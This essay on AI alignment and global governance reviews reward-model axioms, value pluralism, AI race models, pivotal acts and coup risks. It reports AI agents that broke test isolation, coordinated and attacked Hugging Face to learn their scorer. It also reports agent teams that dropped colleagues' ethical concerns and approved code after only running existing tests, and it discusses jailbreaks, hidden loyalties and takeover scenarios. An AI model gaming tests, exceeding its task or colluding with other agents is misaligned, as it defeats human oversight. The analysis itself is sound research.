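Voting theorists judge a rule by the conditions, or axioms, it satisfies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the final ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express it, the method returns that ranking. The chatbot example violates majority consistency, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the reward model's is B, A, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality, because all the raters prefer B to C and the model also ranks B above C.

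Ge and colleagues show that a more restricted reward model can fail both. A linear model scores each answer as a weighted sum of its measured features. It cannot set each answer's score independently, because changing a weight changes the score of every answer with that feature. They prove that training such a model in the usual way can lead it to rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

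A training method can contradict every rater it learns from. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how with a small example, whose two features can be thought of as detail and warmth. A single rater cares mostly about warmth and a little about detail. Answer A is much more detailed than B and equally warm, while C is slightly less detailed than B and slightly warmer. She ranks A first, then C, then B. In two of her three comparisons she chose an answer with far more detail, so a model with a fixed total weight to divide between the features puts nearly all of it on detail. It then ranks B above C, although its only rater preferred C. With several raters, disagreement limits the weights even if no one sets a limit, because large weights make a model confident, and a confident model incurs a large loss whenever a rater disagrees with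 it.

A more flexible model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the unanimity failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width if their weights are bounded in a certain way. Their proofs use answers chosen to produce the failure, so they do not show how often commercial reward models contradict a unanimous preference. They do show that unanimous agreement among raters does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

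One technical remedy, from Ge and colleagues, is a rule for linear models that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard linear model. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and change the data. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, linear models again satisfy unanimity under suitable assumptions, though they may still contradict the majority.

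Siththaranjan and colleagues try to make disagreement visible with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless, without labels showing which was which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. For one version of the new model, ranking answers by the low end of their spread reduced this to 13 per cent, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless questions fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

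That tradeoff is good when the disagreement is over harmful requests. But on assisted dying, the same caution would count heavily against answer A, which 45 per cent of people rank last. In other cases, it could rule out an answer that a small minority hates. Pessimistic ranking gives strong objectors something like a veto, and whether they should have one is a constitutional question.

Two research teams with opposed politics could write the same code for all of these rules and disagree only about which one to run. The research is therefore largely separable from politics. But a training run has to use some rule, and if nobody chooses one, the standard procedure defaults to the Borda count or a distorted version of it. Engineers could make it easier for others to choose by publishing the rule they use and the results the alternatives would have produced.

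### Humanity as the principal

If every selection of raters favours somebody, one response is to have the AI act on behalf of all humanity. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed this for a future superintelligence.

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that people often choose something other than what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after such corrections. For humanity, the corrections go much further. The system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed.

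Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. The programmers would get no larger say than anyone else. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the system would have to stop safely and visibly instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated volition could replace it with a different kind of AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

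Yudkowsky had no method for computing any of this, and he warned he might abandon the idea within a year. He also thought that arguing about what a superintelligence should want distracted from the harder technical work, without which the designers' intentions would make no difference. So he accepted a version of the separation that Gabriel questions. But the proposal still has political content, because somebody must decide what counts as a correction. If Fred's religion forbids diamonds, extrapolation might strengthen his faith or remove it, depending on what "knew more" includes. Yudkowsky hoped the system would revise such choices according to what people would want it to do, but he conceded that the programmers choose where the process starts.

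The proposal also differs from ordinary government by consent. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because humans extrapolate badly and like to interfere in other people's lives. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions, but someone who does not share his confidence in the machine will find the two cases uncomfortably alike. A single system that applied the result to everybody would also have the power that makes people fear a world authority, whether or not a government had created it.

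### Values that may not converge

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to the hope behind this kind of proposal, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and consider it optional, much as geometers can accept or reject Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and get a consistent geometry either way. Most of them are researchers at Google DeepMind, but they give their own opinions, not the company's.

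Leibo and colleagues also think it is probably false. Some disagreements persist among people who are educated, informed and free, such as whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or reward according to effort. If those differences never go away, people searching for the one correct set of values will tend to treat those who differ as mistaken, and the search could become coercive. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, Leibo and colleagues would ask "How can we live together?" Societies answer that question with courts, legislatures, customs and bargains, which people can accept without sharing each other's reasons.

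This reading of Yudkowsky is only partly fair. He thought a grand unifying theory of what people should care about was quite unlikely, and his system was supposed to act only where people's wishes agreed and leave other matters open. But the less those wishes converge, the less the system is allowed to do, and it might do nothing on the questions people fight over. It would then be unambitious rather than tyrannical, which some would welcome, but those questions would still need politics. Leibo and colleagues weaken their own case by largely rejecting the distinction between fact and opinion. They don't need to, because their objection works even if people agree on all the facts and differ only in their values.

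Their alternative is to have many specialised systems. Communities would adjust the norms of the AI they use, within broader limits set by society, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some authority. They call this polycentric governance. It would remove many of the disputes that reward models now settle by averaging. If people who want a recommendation on assisted dying and people who want both sides can use different chatbots, nobody has to choose one of those answers for everyone.

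Giving communities different chatbots does not help when one community's system affects another's members. Suppose two fishing towns share a bay. One town's AI follows its residents' wishes and plans for the largest catch this year, while the other's plans to let the stock recover. Each may serve its own town well, but the plans conflict because both towns fish the same stock. Leibo and colleagues describe how groups' norms spill over onto outsiders, and they acknowledge that reducing the risk of human extinction would require collective action that some will refuse to start and others will try to benefit from without contributing. They want institutions strong enough to prevent any single person, company or AI from dominating the rest, but they do not want one central authority to provide them.

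### Fair procedures and who runs them

Gabriel also assumes that moral disagreement will last. He thinks that even someone who found the true morality could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and suggests three ways to find them. One is to build on principles that already have support across cultures, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting and public discussion.

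Gabriel wants some of these principles to be global, partly because a society may approve of practices that harm its own members, and partly because advanced AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet. Yet none of his methods requires a world authority. Anyone can do Rawls's thought experiment alone, and states wrote and adopted human rights declarations without a world government. The difficulty is reaching substantive agreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, such as transparency and fairness. But the meaning of the principles varied between documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented among the documents' sources.

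A global vote comes closer to requiring a world institution, since somebody has to decide whether individuals or states vote, and on what. But the body that counts the votes does not need the power to enforce the result.

Developers can also bring more people into the training itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes attempts to do this without averaging everyone together. Jury learning keeps different evaluators' judgements separate. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to imitate democratic deliberation by bringing out competing views that people can debate and revise. These methods give more people a say, but somebody still picks the jury and frames the question.

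Public approval of a principle also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter that compares answers, with one voting for the more helpful answer and another for the less toxic one. They find that a reward model can give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. A public assembly could therefore write excellent rules and still get a chatbot that breaks them, so it would need engineers to check the chatbot as well as implement the rules.

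LaCroix argues more broadly that value alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. He draws on the economic study of what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another. He identifies three problems, and fixing one does not fix the others. The objective given to the system may be a poor proxy for the real aim, the people relying on the system may be unable to see what it is doing, and different people may want different things from it.

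Predictive policing shows how technical and political problems combine. A police force wants less crime, but a system cannot measure future crime, so developers train it on past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where officers were already patrolling, so the system sends more officers to heavily policed districts. They make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm the forecast. The residents, who suffer most from the error, have the least access to the data and no say over the objective. Better statistics might correct for patrol patterns, but they would not give residents a right to object.

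LaCroix expects these troubles to grow as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect a wider range of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a precise task and affects few people whose interests conflict. On this account, how far the technical method can be separated from political questions depends on the system. Engineers could build AlphaFold without settling many of these questions, while a general chatbot raises them in almost every conversation.

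LaCroix's conclusion depends partly on a wide definition, since he counts a system as fully aligned only if it serves everyone with a stake in it. Someone who uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment can accept his whole account of predictive policing and still call part of it a governance problem rather than an alignment problem. His other two sources of trouble are also partly technical, and he says that his account complements technical work such as interpretability research. He goes too far in claiming that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for complex aims. He reasons that a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the real aim would already have given developers a better proxy, but people can detect a particular error without a complete measure of success, as critics of arrest data have done.

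He also responds to a proposal by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), which he calls a "fair process" view. As LaCroix presents it, people who disagree about values might agree on a procedure for choosing them, and a system that followed the outcome could count as aligned. He objects that a fair procedure does not fix bad proxies or opaque systems, and that people with more money or expertise will influence any real procedure more than others. The first objection shows that a fair process is not sufficient, though it could still be the best available answer to whose values count. The second applies to every political institution, including the regulators and review boards that LaCroix recommends.

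None of his remedies requires a world authority either. He lists audits, liability, incident reports, public consultation and rights to contest a decision, most of which a city or national government could introduce. A police force answers to a particular public, so a fair process for its software can be local. The two fishing towns need an agreement only with each other. The case for a global procedure gets stronger as a system's effects spread, and is strongest for a system like Yudkowsky's, which would act on everyone.

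Even a global procedure would only produce principles. People who had a fair hearing and lost would have a reason to accept those principles, but some might still build a system that violated them.

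## Whether aligned systems would be enough without a common authority

Many people treat alignment and global governance as substitutes, so that success at either would be enough. They argue that if engineers had a complete technical solution, the world would need little governance, because the builders of powerful AI would get what they aimed for and would mostly aim for something decent. They also argue that if governments could cooperate well enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, nobody would need the technical solution.

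The claim about governments is nearly true by definition, since a superintelligence that nobody builds cannot harm anyone, but it is doubtful whether governments could stop everyone from building one. The claim about engineers is less clear, because it depends on what a "complete" solution means. It could mean a method that works on every system to which somebody applies it, which leaves open whether everybody will apply it. It could also include universal use for good purposes, which assumes that the political work has already been done.

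*Is AI Alignment Enough?*, an online essay, rejects the claim of equivalence. It argues that even if alignment succeeded today, laboratories with no interest in the method would keep building dangerous systems. It says the world needs "human alignment", in which nobody turns on a dangerous AI before someone has proved it aligned, and calls this both necessary and sufficient. Human alignment is sufficient more or less by definition, but it is necessary only if one careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe that other people's aligned systems could not prevent. The essay also counts both persuasion and force as ways of reaching human alignment, so even if its argument is right, it doesn't show that a world authority is necessary.

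### A race in which safety is available at a price

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled developers who know how to be safe and have a reason not to be. Their model has four variables:

- *n*, the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI
- *c*, a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*
- *s*, the safety a team chooses, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety)
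- *e*, enmity, between 0 (a team does not mind who wins) and 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Subtracting *s* from a team's score amounts to an alignment tax, the extra resources or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Every team can choose complete safety from the start, so competition, not ignorance, causes any disaster in the model.

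Suppose *µ* = 2, *e* = 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. If both keep complete safety, each has a one-half chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*µ*, or 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team lowers its safety.

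With five teams, the same cut still gains a team 0.005 but loses it only 0.002, because it would have won only a fifth of the time. So every team lowers its safety. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, and the teams stop cutting when *s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent, although all five could have had complete safety. More competitors make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

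The formulas in the paper also give the risk when teams know their own capability (private information) or everyone's (public information). For *µ* = 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

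Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk wherever there was any, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. Information about capabilities raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*. A leader who is 0.3 ahead at full enmity chooses *s* = 0.3, but would have been more careful without knowing how close the race was. Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

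The model is heavily simplified, with teams choosing once and competing for one prize. It also assumes full enmity, meaning that each team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. That assumption is extreme if the disaster is human extinction. Few executives would hold that view, though some may not believe in the disaster. The percentages are therefore illustrations, but they show how the world could remain in danger even with a method that works perfectly.

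### If safety were cheap

The alignment tax may turn out to be small. In the model, reducing the tax has the same effect as raising *µ*, because both shrink the advantage a team gets by skimping on safety. If five teams at full enmity know nobody's capability, not even their own, cutting the tax to two fifths of its original level removes the risk entirely. If capabilities are public, the same cut lowers the risk only from 67 to about 39 per cent, and cutting the tax to a tenth still leaves 12 per cent, because the two leading teams may be very close. Engineers who reduce the tax therefore reduce the need for governance, and they can do so without negotiating with anyone.

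Some alignment work may even pay for itself, because customers prefer a chatbot that follows instructions. The alignment tax is likely to be higher for failures that customers never notice, such as a hidden aim that would show only in rare circumstances. A company that spends six months ruling out such an aim has nothing new to sell afterward. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, developers who follow safety procedures pay a fee that others avoid and also move more slowly.

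In that model, the danger falls only on the developers who ignore safety procedures. If that were true of real AI, careless developers would have good reason to pay a lot for safety. But in the model from Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster caused by the winner harms everyone. Suppose that twenty developers use an alignment method perfectly and one ignores it, with a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 65 per cent, and would be the same with two hundred careful developers.

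### Restraint without a government

Real companies can watch each other and change course, which may let them slow down without anyone forcing them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and model when two rival firms would stop voluntarily, assuming that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly enough, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Low trust can be worse, because the firms always race to disaster when each thinks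 it likely enough that its rival will race no matter what.

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself. Hiding new systems before release makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

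These firms care only about their own profits, so they tolerate a lot of danger. Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing down to match it would halve that growth. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, both would earn more by racing forever than by keeping pace with the research forever, unless racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 per cent. At 4 per cent a year they would race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 55 per cent. The public has more to lose than two firms' profits, so it would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. That is a strong argument for regulating the firms, even if they are capable of restraint.

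The two kinds of model give different results about the effect of seeing what a rival is doing. Armstrong and colleagues find that seeing a rival's capability is dangerous because a team then knows how much risk it needs to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible when firms can see each other's behaviour, because each can punish the other for speeding up. The difference comes mostly from whether developers choose once or keep adjusting, as real developers do. Opening laboratories to outside evaluators would therefore probably help, and this requires much less than a world authority.

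Other papers reach bleaker or more hopeful conclusions because they make different assumptions about how much the winner of a race would gain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner's advantage over the runner-up is so great that players race however large the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, because people overestimate that advantage and racing provokes opponents to race too. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the advantage, and developers' beliefs about it may matter more than its true size.

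### Aligned systems as a defence

The careless laboratory would be less frightening if everyone else's aligned systems could contain the damage. Christiano has examined what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do something equivalent. For example, they too could make money, build better computers or win allies. If the assumption holds and aligned systems start with 95 per cent of the world's computing power, their users would keep roughly that share of influence, and one bad laboratory would not be a serious threat.

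Christiano himself considers several ways the assumption could fail. Copying a rival's strategy works well in a contest for money or influence, but badly when the attacker can destroy what the defender needs. An AI could release a plague that harms only living things, and people could not protect themselves by releasing one in return. The alignment tax also weakens the defence, because a system that needs extra computation to stay aligned gets less done with the same computers.

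Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to develop technologies that favour defenders over attackers. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development would make a plague less deadly, and software with fewer flaws would be harder to attack. Part of the appeal for him is political, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful body that watches everyone in case someone is dangerous.

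Such defences would be useful even if alignment failed, but they are hard to rely on against a system more inventive than the people who planned them, and they need to be in place before an attack. Building owners will also tend to buy too few air filters, because the filters partly benefit people outside the building. National governments have long dealt with similar problems through taxes and building codes. Defence becomes a much larger political project when the aligned system is supposed to disable other people's AI before it can attack, a step known in some alignment plans as a pivotal act.

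### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

All of this assumes that the danger comes from unaligned systems. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that aligning every system would not make them safe. Alignment "does not compose", Großmann argues, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned, and even an aligned group can do harm once it meets other groups, institutions and new incentives.

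In one of his examples, no machine misbehaves. Public bodies accept comments, applications and legal filings from anyone, and they can cope because each one takes time to write. If AI assistants make writing them almost effortless, the office that must read them can collapse even when each assistant does exactly what its user wants. Assistants that each serve their own user do not add up to a common purpose. The two fishing towns that share a bay have the same problem on a smaller scale.

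This argument identifies a serious danger only if the combined effects would be severe. Großmann argues that they could be, because in a complex society small changes can build on each other and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. He imagines hackers who can attack familiar systems but would give up on an unfamiliar one. They get in because an aligned AI gives them permissible help, explaining the software and interpreting its error messages. This could happen, but people cannot estimate a danger they cannot foresee, so the example supports watching for such effects more than it supports any forecast of them.

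Experiments provide evidence about a narrower case, in which several agents work for the same principal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. They wrote ten business problems based on cases in which US regulators had punished companies. One problem was to raise the profits of a regional bank, a goal that one real lender had pursued through discrimination. AI agents acting as specialists, managers and interns exchanged emails and drafted a proposal for the client. A single agent got the same request and was told to imagine the discussion among such a team. There were also two programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles, where false stories drew more readers, and the other was to choose which intensive-care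 patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better for the client than single agents but worse by the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. An AI grader rated the business proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some single agents had refused the work, which earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams judged 74 proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, giving single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38.

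The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work into small pieces, and an agent asked only for a financial projection did not consider whom the plan might hurt. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored them and later dropped them from the correspondence. In the programming tasks, agents assigned to review code often ran the existing tests and approved it.

The results change with the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the business proposals fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the gap on the sepsis task almost disappeared. On the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14 because teams and single agents improved by the same amount. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. One scored low for ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and the other was bad at following teamwork instructions.

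Großmann cites this study among others, and he concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a large concession because the studies show that imperfectly aligned agents can do worse together, while his thesis is about what would happen if alignment succeeded. The Opus 4.5 results even suggest that better training of individual agents sometimes carries over to the group, though it did so on only two of three kinds of task and so is not guaranteed.

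### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a much larger example of group behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the main period of the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, using records that OpenAI supplied (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

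METR thinks the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their peers. One reasoned, in a passage Großmann quotes, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

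Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were already looking for ways to cheat when they found each other. Working together made their cheating far more ambitious but did not start it. METR relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records, so the finer details are uncertain. The incident is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what hundreds will do together, but it did not test what aligned agents would do.

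A world authority would be an odd remedy for either case, because one company ran all the agents in the attack, and a customer could test an AI team before hiring it. Großmann wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, clear responsibility on whoever deploys an agent, and institutions that can adapt quickly, with technical alignment as a complement to political measures. He mentions cross-border harm, where a system is legal in one country and illegal in another, but doesn't ask for a global body to deal with it.

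### Obedient systems and the people who own them

Successful alignment could also make politics worse. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to seize a country. A leader might use AI systems loyal to the leader alone in place of soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. Someone inside a company might build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later adopted, or keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

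The loyal army would be a success of intent alignment, so better alignment methods would not remove this danger. Some people who think alignment is enough reply that the researchers who first control such systems are mostly decent and would use them for everyone's benefit. Perhaps they would, but control might not stay with them, because boards can dismiss researchers and governments can seize what they build.

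Davidson and his co-authors propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access so that no one person controls the most capable systems. A single country could adopt all of these, and a world authority could increase the risk of a coup by giving a would-be dictator one institution to capture instead of many. But if the country at risk has a large lead in AI, other countries also have a stake in its audits and no way to require them.

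In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small changes, none of which requires a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and the revenue comes from a few companies, the government can neglect its citizens and lose little revenue. This could happen even if each company's systems are perfectly aligned and each manager who replaces a worker with a cheaper machine is making a sensible choice.

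Aligning each system with its owner would not stop this process, because the owners' choices drive it. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing it will take international coordination and comprehensive regulation, among other things. Coordination matters because a country that kept people in jobs that machines did better might fall behind its competitors. Still, the scenario is a chain of predictions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the decline in human power. Voters would also have years to notice and object, and while they still had influence, taxing AI companies and sharing the revenue among citizens could offset some of the loss.

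### How far national law could go

A law that binds only some developers can achieve much of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all of them would. In the earlier race with five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster was 60 per cent. If four of the teams are in a country that passes a law requiring complete safety, and the fifth is abroad, the foreign team now does best by choosing *s* = 0.7. It is more careful than before because it can take less risk and still beat rivals that no longer cut corners. It wins 35 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster falls to between 10 and 11 per cent.

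The law also benefits the country that passes it. Without it, one of the country's four teams wins the race 80 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of those wins produce a safe AI, so the country gets a safe AI 32 per cent of the time. With the law, its teams win only 65 per cent of the time, but their AI is always safe. Under these assumptions, a government that refused to regulate for fear of losing the race would roughly halve its chance of getting a safe AI.

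This depends on the size of the tax. If safety were four times as expensive, the foreign team would win about nine races in ten, and the law would raise the country's chance of getting a safe AI from 8 to only about 11 per cent. The calculation also treats the country's four teams as interchangeable, although their shareholders would care which one won, and it assumes that inspectors have tests good enough to enforce the law.

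National law does not bind the fifth team, whose mistakes could harm everyone. If that team's government accepted the same rule by treaty, the risk in the model would fall to zero without a world authority, because both countries would have consented. A treaty among the handful of states where anyone can build such systems would not need a world authority either. There is a case for an authority over states that refuse only if some government shelters a developer whose failure would endanger other countries, and offers, pressure and defensive technology cannot reduce that danger enough. That case gets stronger as the technology gets cheaper, because more states could then shelter such a developer.

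## Alignment plans that include control over everyone else's AI

Some alignment researchers have proposed stopping careless developers without a treaty. Whoever first built a powerful AI system that reliably obeyed its builders would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Because the engineers would be working towards control of other people's AI from the beginning, this plan is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep alignment separate from world politics.

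### What counts as a singleton

The strongest form of such control would be a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. The agency it describes can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

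Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. People might hardly notice such a machine in daily life if it only guaranteed their security. If every advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who held them, as the agency, even without an organisation.

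Bostrom also imagines a moral code that enforces itself by requiring its followers to favour one another. Suppose chipmakers sold only to laboratories that accepted inspection, and those laboratories refused to do business with anyone outside the arrangement. Once enough companies had joined, the others would lose money by staying out, and the rule could spread across the world without a government. A rule about chips alone would probably be too narrow for Bostrom, because he requires the code to coordinate behaviour across world society towards some goal.

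So a singleton need not be a government, and a world government isn't a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, but a bad one ruins a whole civilisation. When a state is badly run today, people can leave it, copy its neighbours or watch it lose ground to them, but a singleton has no neighbours. With good enough surveillance, it might also last forever.

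Bostrom forecast that a singleton would, more likely than not, eventually form. He warned that creating one by force in a world with several strong powers could be damaging and dangerous, but one route he described was for a group with a decisive lead in AI to use it to prevent anyone else from catching up.

### What a pivotal act is for

Alignment researchers call a step of this kind a pivotal act. The original definition is wider and covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The online post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes this definition, warns that people are tempted to stretch it, and suggests that most of them picked up the term from context.

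In the wide sense, a pivotal act need not control anybody. One standard example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs copies of them at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do 10,000 years of alignment work in one year, while every other developer remained free to continue. In most of the debate, though, the term refers to an act that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI.

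Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why he considered such an act necessary. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across roughly the whole range of human tasks. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world with AGI, five others would be able to as well. If all the big developers held back, they would only delay the danger until smaller ones caught up, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. Building something safe but weak would not help either. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

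His usual example of a sufficient act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train most AI. He says he does not advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required and as a test for alignment proposals. He thinks a method that could not align a system capable of something that large does not solve the problem.

In one respect, the plan requires very little alignment. *AGI Ruin* distinguishes two kinds of system. The first acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and nobody would need to stop it. The second is corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down although it does not fully share their values. Yudkowsky thought both were out of reach, but the corrigible system less so. It would need to complete one task without killing everyone, and he said he would accept a chance of just under 50 per cent that it killed more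 than a billion people. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had described a similar plan in milder terms. Under that plan, a careful project would build an aligned system with only the capabilities it needed to end the period of acute danger, and humanity could then take its time over the larger questions.

Yudkowsky argues that the plan also requires an AI that could kill everyone but reliably does not, because no AI weak enough to be harmless could prevent others from building AGI. The operators could not check the AI's strategy beforehand, because they need the AI for the steps they cannot work out themselves.

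Limiting the system also makes the political problem worse. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal at least tried to account for what all of humanity would want. A corrigible system takes orders from its operators, so the version that is easier to engineer gives more power to the few people who run it.

### The argument, step by step

The AI researcher Andrew Critch heard the case for acting alone from dozens of people, some of them joking, and at least a dozen who meant it. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) sets it out in three steps, which amount to this:

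1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second if "the group allows" becomes "the world allows". But he denies that the conclusion follows, and he is right, because the argument needs at least three more premises: that nobody else would stop the other projects in time, even with the first group's help; that the group can tell whether its own system is aligned well enough for the task; and that acting without other people's consent would be less bad than the danger it removed.

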